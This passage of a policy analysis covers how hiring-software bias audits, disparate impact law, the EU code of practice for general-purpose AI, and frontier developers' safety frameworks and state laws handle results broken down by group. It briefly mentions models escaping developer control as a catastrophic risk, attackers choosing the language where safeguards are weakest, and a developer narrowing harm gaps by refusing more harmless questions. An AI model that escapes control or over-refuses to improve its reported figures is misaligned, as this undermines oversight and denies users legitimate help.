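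New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 confirming that state law allows disparate impact claims, including claims about automated tools. The rules cover housing and lending as well as jobs. As in a federal case, the results by group come out when someone brings a complaint, not in a routine report.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act took a more preventive approach. Proskauer's *AI Bias Audits* (2025) describes the version then due to take effect, under which an employer would have to assess a high-risk tool every year and within 90 days of a substantial change. An employer that found discrimination would have 90 days to tell the state attorney general. If an employer met these duties, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. The assessment had to analyse the risk of discrimination, but the Act did not prescribe a table of results by group.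 Legislators postponed the start to June 2026 under pressure to narrow the law, so the original text is more useful as an example of how to design a duty than as a guide to what Colorado employers must do now.

New York City is the main place in the United States where employers must publish impact ratios for hiring software.

### The case for the federal retreat

The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that disparate impact liability pushes employers to discriminate. Almost every hiring method favours one group or another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its decisions to balance the results across groups. The opinion cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination, since the city had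 no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

The opinion would let claimants win only if the circumstances suggest that the employer probably meant to discriminate. It would make three changes to the steps of a case:

- The claimant would need strong evidence that the practice itself caused the gap.
- The employer would have to show only that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Tests and background checks would normally count as job-related.
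- The claimant's alternative would have to work just as well and cost no more.

The opinion also objects to the burden of keeping detailed records. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose hiring process has an adverse impact should carry out a study to show that the process is valid. The opinion counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items that the employer must document, depending on the type of study, and mentions a popular 192-page guide to these requirements. The Guidelines ask for a study only when there is an adverse impact, but an employer can't know whether there is one without comparing the groups.

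EEOC chair Andrea Lucas made a similar case against the EEO-1 form. She argued that collecting data on workers' race and sex may encourage stereotyping and lead companies to discriminate in order to diversify. The agency also said it could enforce the law without the form, and that its burden outweighed its benefit.

These arguments are strongest against crude uses of group results. The four-fifths rule flags many small employers by chance, and an employer that responds by hiring to a ratio would be treating people unfairly. The arguments are weaker as reasons not to measure group results, because an employer that finds its tool rejects more women than men does not have to set a quota. It could drop an irrelevant criterion, such as unbroken employment, or choose another tool.

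Even so, the opinion could make developers wary of acting on what they find, because it treats a neutral change made to alter the racial balance as intentional discrimination. On that view, a developer that retrained its model because the model passed too few Black applicants might be breaking the law, while one that never checked for this would be safer. Title VII already bans employers from adjusting test scores by race. It is less clear whether that ban, or the ruling in *Ricci*, would stop a developer from improving a model before anyone has used it to judge an applicant.

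### The case against it

Critics reply that a test of intent fits software badly, because a model has no motive and the people who built and bought it may have wanted it to be fair. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* quotes Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the EEOC, on the growing use of AI in employment and the "inherent biases" it can contain.

The choice of test matters a great deal for the CV tool from the example under the EU AI Act, which rejects suitable women more often than suitable men. Under the approach of the Office of Legal Counsel, the employer would probably win, since a tool that usually identifies suitable applicants is a reasonable way to choose them. Under the Uniform Guidelines, if a gap in selection rates counted as adverse impact, the employer would have to show how well the scores predict job performance. Neither the employer nor the developer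 intended the gap, so only the second approach would put much pressure on them to fix it.

The opinion also fits poorly with Congress's decision in 1991 to write disparate impact into Title VII. Congress could instead have rejected the Supreme Court's view in *Griggs* that the law was aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The Office of Legal Counsel answers that judges must read the statute narrowly to avoid a conflict with the Constitution, and it relies on a 2026 Supreme Court ruling that read voting rights law this way. The Supreme Court has not yet applied the same reasoning to Title VII.

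The strongest practical objection is that rejected applicants lack evidence, because they can't see how an employer treated thousands of others. Private lawsuits are a slow way to find out. Mobley sued in 2023, and by late 2026 his lawyers had neither Workday's bias tests nor its customers' applicant data. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups say that the EEOC will lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination when it stops collecting the EEO-1 form.

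That loss also affects cases of intentional discrimination, which both sides agree is illegal. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can help to prove intent, for example when an employer routinely turns away one group. If employers stop keeping results by group and the government stops collecting workforce figures, claimants will find intentional discrimination harder to prove.

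## What happened when New York City required published group results

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish how often it selects people of each sex and race. The rule, Local Law 144, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Few employers have published an audit, and many of the published figures can't show how an employer's software treats that employer's applicants.

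### What employers must publish

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants in the city that it uses the tool. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

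The summary gives each group's selection rate if the tool selects candidates, or its scoring rate if the tool scores them. The scoring rate is the share of the group that scored above the median for everyone in the audit. The summary also gives each group's impact ratio, which is calculated from these rates.

Employers must publish these figures for each sex, for each race or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The federal guidance of 1979 let employers skip combinations. But the law does not require figures for age or disability, so an audit of the CV tool in the earlier example would not show that it rejects half of the suitable women over 50. Auditors may also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

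The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a claim under other anti-discrimination laws.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the scoring rate has a weakness too, because employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and half of each group scores above the median, so the published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 140 of them are men, the real selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

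### Few employers published anything

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits from 391 employers as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found that only 18 of the employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice for applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the rates could be different for warehouses or restaurants.

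Later searches also found few reports. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found reports from 31 organisations, some of them software vendors rather than employers. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies, so these numbers don't prove that they are breaking it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit. When researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which someone who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is hiding one or never needed one.

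Employers also have a reason to hold back bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a low impact ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. In interviews for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The study also reports estimates from people in the industry that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule.

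Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from published reports were below 0.8. They also knew of one employer that had taken its report down, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Selective publication would explain this pattern, but the evidence for it comes mostly from what auditors said about their clients.

Gerchick and colleagues later analysed 116 audits and found more low figures. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The two results are hard to compare, because an audit with twenty ratios counts towards the 53% even if only one of them is low. Some low ratios are probably due to chance, especially in small groups.

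All the low ratios came from comparing races, or combinations of race and sex. If the law had required results by sex alone, every one of these audits would have appeared to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

### Applicants who don't state their race or sex

An auditor can calculate a group's selection rate only from applicants whose group is known. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those without. The law requires the summary to state how many people the calculation left out, but not how many of them the tool selected.

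A tool that passes on the published data could fail if the missing data were included. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, and another 300 applicants don't state their sex. The published impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. If all 300 were women and the tool rejected every one, it would have selected 450 of 1,300 women, or 35%, and the ratio would be 0.69. If it selected every one instead, the women's rate would be 58%, higher than the men's.

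Gerchick and colleagues used this method to find the range of possible results for each group. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, its true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 when the other groups' rates were kept fixed.

That is a worst case, and they acknowledge the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing the selection rate for applicants whose group is unknown. If the tool in the example had selected 120 of the 300, at most 180 rejected women could be missing from the figures, and the lowest possible rate for women would rise from 35% to 38%.

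The problem is worst for small groups. Many audits included few or no applicants recorded as American Indian or Native Hawaiian, so with even a little missing data, their true impact ratio could be almost anything. The 2% rule removes many of these groups from the reports. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, auditors had used the rule to leave out 20% of the impact ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

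### One average for several employers

The law allows an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This makes groups larger and the figures less noisy, but it can hide what happens at each employer. Suppose two employers use the same software for different jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 for women |
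| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 for men |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.89 for women |

Each employer's ratio is far below four-fifths, with employer A favoring men and the other favoring women. Their combined ratio of 0.89 appears to satisfy the rule, and both could post it on their websites. A woman applying to employer A would have no way of knowing that it selects men at twice the rate of women.

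*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games, screened all of the applications. Across all jobs, its software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

The researchers then separately examined each job for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a job as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The software had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of jobs, even after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the number of jobs tested. Those jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful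 racial group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed.

Bommasani and colleagues couldn't measure how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so the gaps don't prove illegal discrimination. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race. But the study gives a good reason to report results by job, as federal guidelines already expect employers to do. The city's worked example, however, appears to combine the data from every job and employer.

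Even results for one employer can hide gaps between types of job. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a job service run by the city of Barcelona, whose staff use a vendor's software to find candidates. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, not a statistically significant difference. But the service shortlisted women at 76% of the men's rate for full-time jobs and 79% for jobs with mid-range salaries. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men.

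Galdón-Clavell argues that the service would have passed an audit of overall rates like those in New York. The Barcelona data didn't include candidates' skills or experience, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the software, the staff or the candidates.

Readers of New York audits often can't tell whose data the results come from. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain some identical results. Pooled data could explain this, but the reports didn't make clear whether the data was pooled. An employer's audit may include very little data from its own applicants.

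### Choosing data that look fair

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules mostly leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer pays the auditor, so both may prefer choices that produce a good result.

Gerchick and colleagues discuss the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the most flattering figures. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply every quarter, and a tool selects on average 50% of the men and 35% of the women, a true impact ratio of 0.70. Luck would lift the measured ratio to 0.8 or more in about 13% of quarters. An auditor who checks four quarters and reports only the best has about a 43% chance of publishing a ratio of at least 0.8. The figure would be accurate for that quarter, but readers couldn't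 tell that the auditor had rejected three others.

Developers can do the same with models. If a developer trains 20 equally accurate versions and keeps the one with the best impact ratio on the audit data, part of its advantage is probably luck, and its ratio will tend to be worse for new applicants. Choosing the fairer version is still sensible, but the published figure should come from data that wasn't used to make the choice.

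The impact ratio also depends on the comparison group. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 compared with the small group and 0.84 compared with white applicants. The law requires comparison with the group that has the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed contained a ratio above 1, so the auditors must have compared at least some groups with one that didn't have the highest rate.

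An auditor may use invented "test data" if there are too few real records for a statistically significant result. About 16% of reports used test data, 75% used real records, and the rest were unclear. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. If every group's scores come from the same random process, the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the real tool behaves. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

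Some companies have presented weak audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

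### What the city checked

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits.

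All 32 companies had already published something. The department got their names from research by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review is weak evidence about companies that published nothing. But because the reports were public, outsiders were able to collect them when the city hadn't, which gave two public bodies something to check.

The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline. Operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place, and one told the caller to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers break the law. Even an applicant who reached the right office would struggle to know whether an employer had used a tool that the law covers.

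The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better checks of published audits. It declined to look for violations without a complaint or to fully investigate all those the Comptroller had identified. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the City Council ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

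### Does publishing results change behaviour?

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers post each new report at the same web address, replacing the previous year's. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Comparing reports over time would also mean little if employers publish only good results.

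The law was meant to work partly through applicants, who could avoid employers with biased software. But the Cornell students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for each audit report, and none of the reports they found explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants would also need to know how biased human decisions would be, and the law doesn't require that figure. Wright and colleagues think the law is more likely to work by making employers measure their tools' bias and consider whether they need the tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

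Better evidence that publication can change products comes from face analysis. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, returned to the three companies that *Gender Shades* had named for misclassifying darker-skinned women. They ran the same test again, on the same portraits, and added two companies that the original study had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

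| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their overall error rates fell too, so they did not narrow the gap by making their products worse for everyone else.

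The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that being named made a difference, but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on the portraits before, so they might have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The named companies also knew which test they had done badly on and could have focused on improving their results on it. Publication has not had the same effect on face recognition, where NIST has reported results by group since 2019 and large gaps remained in 2026.

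A Danish law on pay offers a stronger test because it applied only to companies with at least 35 employees. From 2006, these companies had to produce pay statistics by sex and share them with their staff, but only for occupations with at least ten men and ten women. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) compared companies just above the cutoff with slightly smaller ones that didn't have to report.

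The law narrowed the pay gap by about two percentage points, or 13% of its earlier size, mainly by slowing the growth of men's pay. The statistics went to employees rather than the public, so mandatory reporting can change behaviour even when the results aren't published.

### What carries over to model developers

The face analysis study is the closest match for chatbots. Raji and Buolamwini chose the test, ran it on every company's product and published the results. A researcher can do the same with a chatbot by sending it identical requests in English and Hindi, and the developer can't choose the data, opt out or withhold a bad figure. But a chatbot's failures in a long conversation about self-harm may be much harder to fix than a face classifier's errors, which may be reduced fairly directly by training it on more portraits of darker-skinned women.

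The Danish result depends on conditions that developers may not face. An employer sets its own wages, and its staff can use the figures to ask for a raise or look for another job. A Hindi speaker who learns that a chatbot is less safe in Hindi can switch to a safer one only if rivals publish comparable results. The way the pay gap narrowed also points to a risk for AI safety reports. A developer could close a gap in harmful answers by refusing more harmless questions from everyone, and readers could detect this only if the report included both the rate of harmful answers and the rate of refusals to harmless questions.

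New York's experience is least relevant to AI safety reports on the questions of who the law covers and whether they have access to the test results. Local Law 144 applies to employers, who often can't examine how their software works and can say that it plays only a minor part in their decisions. That argument would be harder to make under a law that named the developers of particular models, and those developers already have the test results.

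The problems with the data could be just as bad. Developers usually write their own test prompts, so they have even more freedom to choose flattering data than an auditor working with real job applications. Missing demographic data would barely affect results by language, since the prompt shows which language the user speaks to the chatbot. But a chatbot usually has no record of a user's race or disability, so a developer that used real conversations to report results for those groups would face the same gaps as New York's auditors.

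## Systemic-risk reports and frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable AI models already write long safety reports for regulators and, unlike New York's employers, run the tests themselves. They mostly divide the results by kind of danger, such as biological weapons or hacking, and seldom by who would be harmed. Neither the EU's rules for these reports nor the developers' own safety policies expressly require a separate result for any group of people.

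The EU has the most detailed rules. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must assess and reduce those risks, and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that it has done so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

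*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, covers dangerous capabilities. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the European Commission, wrote it. In a statement published alongside the chapter, they said they had assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have to follow its rules. They also recommended regular reviews, for example every two years.

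The code's text has probably not changed since July 2025, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, still describes the eighth commitment as it stood then. But enforcement has changed. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

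### Four dangers that every provider must assess

The code names four "specified" systemic risks, which every provider that signs it must assess:

- **Weapons:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
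- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Discrimination belongs to a wider set of risks, outside the four, that a provider must consider but may then set aside. The provider first lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code gives examples, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and democratic processes. The provider then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

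A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on the model. A provider might conclude that discrimination does not meet the first condition because weaker models stereotype people too. It would then have no duty under this part of the code to test for discrimination, but it would still have to describe how it identified systemic risks, so a regulator could question the decision.

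Providers also have less freedom in setting limits for the four specified risks. For each one, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. If a provider identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it can use other criteria where tiers aren't suitable. The code doesn't require a separate limit for each group in either case.

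### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

By the time a provider puts a model on the market, it must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office can allow up to 15 extra business days if the provider sends an interim report. For its most capable models, the provider must usually update the report at least every six months.

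Measure 7.3 of the code requires the provider to supply all test results that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and to explain how it ran and scored the tests. The provider must also compare scores between versions of the model, between test settings and, where applicable, with human performance. These comparisons are useful because the same model can be much safer in one product than in another, as the Claude Fable 5.1 card illustrates. The code does not require the same comparison between languages or groups of people.

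"All results" would presumably include results by language if the provider had calculated them and they were relevant to one of the dangers. But on a literal reading, a provider that tested its safeguards in ten languages could comply by sending only the average, if that was all it had calculated.

The provider must also send at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, plus any other examples important for understanding a risk. Samwald and colleagues included the samples so that others could interpret the results independently. Five examples can show what kind of tasks a test contains and whether the grading looks sensible, but they reveal very little about a small group.

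Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, 50 of them in Hindi, and the model gives harmful answers to half of the Hindi prompts. Five random samples will include no Hindi prompt about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and will include a harmful Hindi answer about 12% of the time. The AI Office would need about 60 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one Hindi prompt.

The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples, so five is a minimum. With enough samples, the Office could group the results by language itself, but it could group them by race or disability only if the provider had recorded those traits. The provider must also keep a detailed description of its tests and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

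The public gets much less:

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All results relevant to systemic risks | A high-level description |
| Single test items | At least five random samples per test, and more on request | None required |
| Why the provider considers the risks acceptable | A detailed justification | Not expressly required |
| How the provider chose which risks to assess | A description of the process | Not expressly required |
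| Results by language or group | Not expressly required | Not expressly required |

A provider must publish even the summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer.

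There are good reasons to keep some details confidential. A complete record of testing a model for biological weapons risks could contain instructions that help an attacker, and publishing the languages in which a model's safeguards are weakest would tell attackers which ones to use. These risks come from publication, so they are not reasons to avoid calculating the results or sending them to the AI Office.

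The code requires providers to include the harm and "the victim or affected group" when they report serious incidents to the AI Office. They must report within ten days of learning that their model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

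Incident reports can show that a group has been harmed but not how often. If three of a provider's four serious incidents involved teenagers, the AI Office would have reason to investigate. To know whether teenagers faced a higher risk, it would need to know how much they use the model and how many incidents went unreported. Incident reports also arrive after the harm, whereas test results can be available before the model goes on sale.

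### Why discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including discrimination. In its comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights organisation, criticised the drafters for treating speculative risks as more important than harms that were already happening, and asked them to expand the entry on discrimination.

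The drafters instead moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one in the third draft, from March 2025, as Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* points out. In notes to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they explained that they wanted the compulsory list to focus on risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. They accepted that some of the omitted risks were serious, but thought that other laws dealt with them better. These included the Act's own rules for AI systems, data protection law and two laws on large online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

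CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes both reasons. On the first, it notes that the Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions fundamental rights, and that one of its recitals gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The Act also states that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A stereotype can affect far more people in a model that underlies thousands of products than in one that few companies use.

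CDT also argues that some discrimination comes from advanced capabilities. It cites research in which larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understood the dialect better. This is CDT's best evidence under the drafters' test, because the harm increased with the model's scale. But the research covers only one dialect and models that are now old, so it doesn't show that prejudice generally gets worse as models improve.

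On the second reason, CDT goes through the other laws and finds gaps in each:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to high-risk systems, and a product built on a powerful model may not be one.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.
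- Data protection law may apply to a model, but this often has to be decided case by case.

Suppose a general chatbot gives less careful health advice in Maltese than in English. The duty to record accuracy by group probably doesn't apply unless the provider markets the chatbot for a high-risk use. If the chatbot also isn't part of a large platform, and the provider decides that the problem isn't a systemic risk, then perhaps nobody has to measure it.

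The drafters' position is stronger for uses that the Act already covers, such as hiring. The company that sells a CV-screening tool knows what the tool is for and who will use it, so it can test it by group more realistically than the model's developer can. But if unequal treatment comes from the underlying model, the company may be unable to fix it. CDT also complains that the code does not require model developers to share much information with companies that build on their models. A joint letter that CDT (2025) published adds that developers could refuse to share information on optional risks they had not selected.

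The letter also warns that outside evaluators would examine only the risks that providers had identified. An evaluator hired to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would have no duty to ask whether the provider should also have identified discrimination as a risk.

The final code moved slightly towards the critics. Unlike the third draft, it includes "reach-dependent" among the characteristics that can make a risk systemic, and it lists capabilities that could cause serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights as a possible source of risk. It also no longer describes the other risks as for "potential consideration". But a risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities, and the compulsory list still has the same four dangers.

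The drafters had also narrowed the duty to publish. According to their notes, the second draft required providers to publish redacted versions of their safety frameworks and Model Reports. The third required publication only where necessary to assess or reduce risk, which the drafters said was closer to the Act. CDT objected that this made secrecy the default. Those who wanted discrimination on the compulsory list could therefore see less of what providers had tested instead.

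### What the companies' own frameworks promise

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. It states which ones the developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The three leading US developers wrote theirs before the code existed, and they revise them often. These were the main features of the versions in force at the end of 2025:

| Framework | Dangers with their own thresholds | What the company undertook to disclose |
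|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Capability results for each danger, and its reasons for releasing the model |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | The same four kinds of weapon; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research | Information for governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not reduced |

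None of the three required results by language, age or any other group. Their thresholds describe what a model can do, such as give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. A single result for the whole model is usually enough to decide whether it has crossed a threshold of this kind.

The frameworks also differed on manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a separate danger until April 2025, when it removed the category and left the problem to its other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The code requires providers to assess manipulation, so a signatory can't rely only on the categories in its own framework. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had explained how its safety work matches the code.

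Developers can give a lot of detail about dangerous capabilities without dividing the results by group. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared how eight companies described their efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests. It recorded details such as flexible limits on how much text a model could generate in hacking tests, and the share of weapons questions that a model answered correctly at least once in five tries. Such details matter because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

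Even results for the same danger are hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. It also finds that they less consistently address special settings such as trusted access programmes, in which selected users may get a version of the model with different safeguards. Reporting a separate result for those users would be a form of reporting by group, but it would group people who might cause harm rather than people who might suffer it.

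### What recent system cards add voluntarily

System cards cover more than the dangers in the frameworks, and some developers report results for particular groups of users. OpenAI, for example, gave separate scores for under-18s in the GPT-6 Astra card without waiting for a rule about systemic risk. Voluntary reports can also leave out this kind of detail. Anthropic ran tests that would reveal differences between languages and traits, but published only the combined results in its card for Claude Fable 5.1.

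Developers decide what each card includes and can drop a result from the next one. If OpenAI stopped giving scores for under-18s, readers couldn't tell whether the scores had worsened or the company had just shortened the document. A reporting duty would be most valuable for keeping the categories the same from one model to the next.

### State laws on frontier developers

Three US states have turned parts of this voluntary practice into law. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

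SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that harmed hundreds of teenagers in separate conversations would not normally qualify, because the harm would not come from one incident.

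SB 53 requires developers to list the languages that a new model supports, but not to report how safe the model is in each. A developer could list 50 languages after testing its safeguards only in English. But if its published framework promised tests in each language, failing to run them could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives developers some reason to make only general promises.

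From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will similarly require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A published framework shows the developer's rules for testing, but those rules need not include any breakdown by group.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits reveal about groups depends on what the auditor has to check. If the auditor only has to check whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer that had never tested its safeguards in Hindi could pass, provided the framework didn't mention languages. The audits required by New York City's hiring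 law are weaker in many ways, but that law does specify which groups they must cover.

### When catastrophic harm reaches everyone

One defence of this approach is that a catastrophe would affect everyone. A pathogen can spread from country to country, and a cyberattack on a power grid cuts off every home that depends on it. If a model could help someone cause either, the developer should withhold that ability from the public, and breaking down the expected victims by age or race would not change that decision. The time this takes might be better spent improving the test.

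This argument is convincing when the question is whether a model has a dangerous ability. Catastrophes do not harm everyone equally. A disease may kill mainly older people, and a power cut is most dangerous for people who rely on medical equipment. But a developer doesn't need to know who would be harmed most to decide that its model should not help anyone start an epidemic. Figures on who is most at risk would be more useful to the hospitals and public authorities that prepare for one.

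The defence works less well for safeguards. If a model is able to explain how to make a weapon, its developer may still release it because it refuses to do so. The average refusal rate then matters less than the lowest one, because an attacker can choose the language, product and wording that work best.

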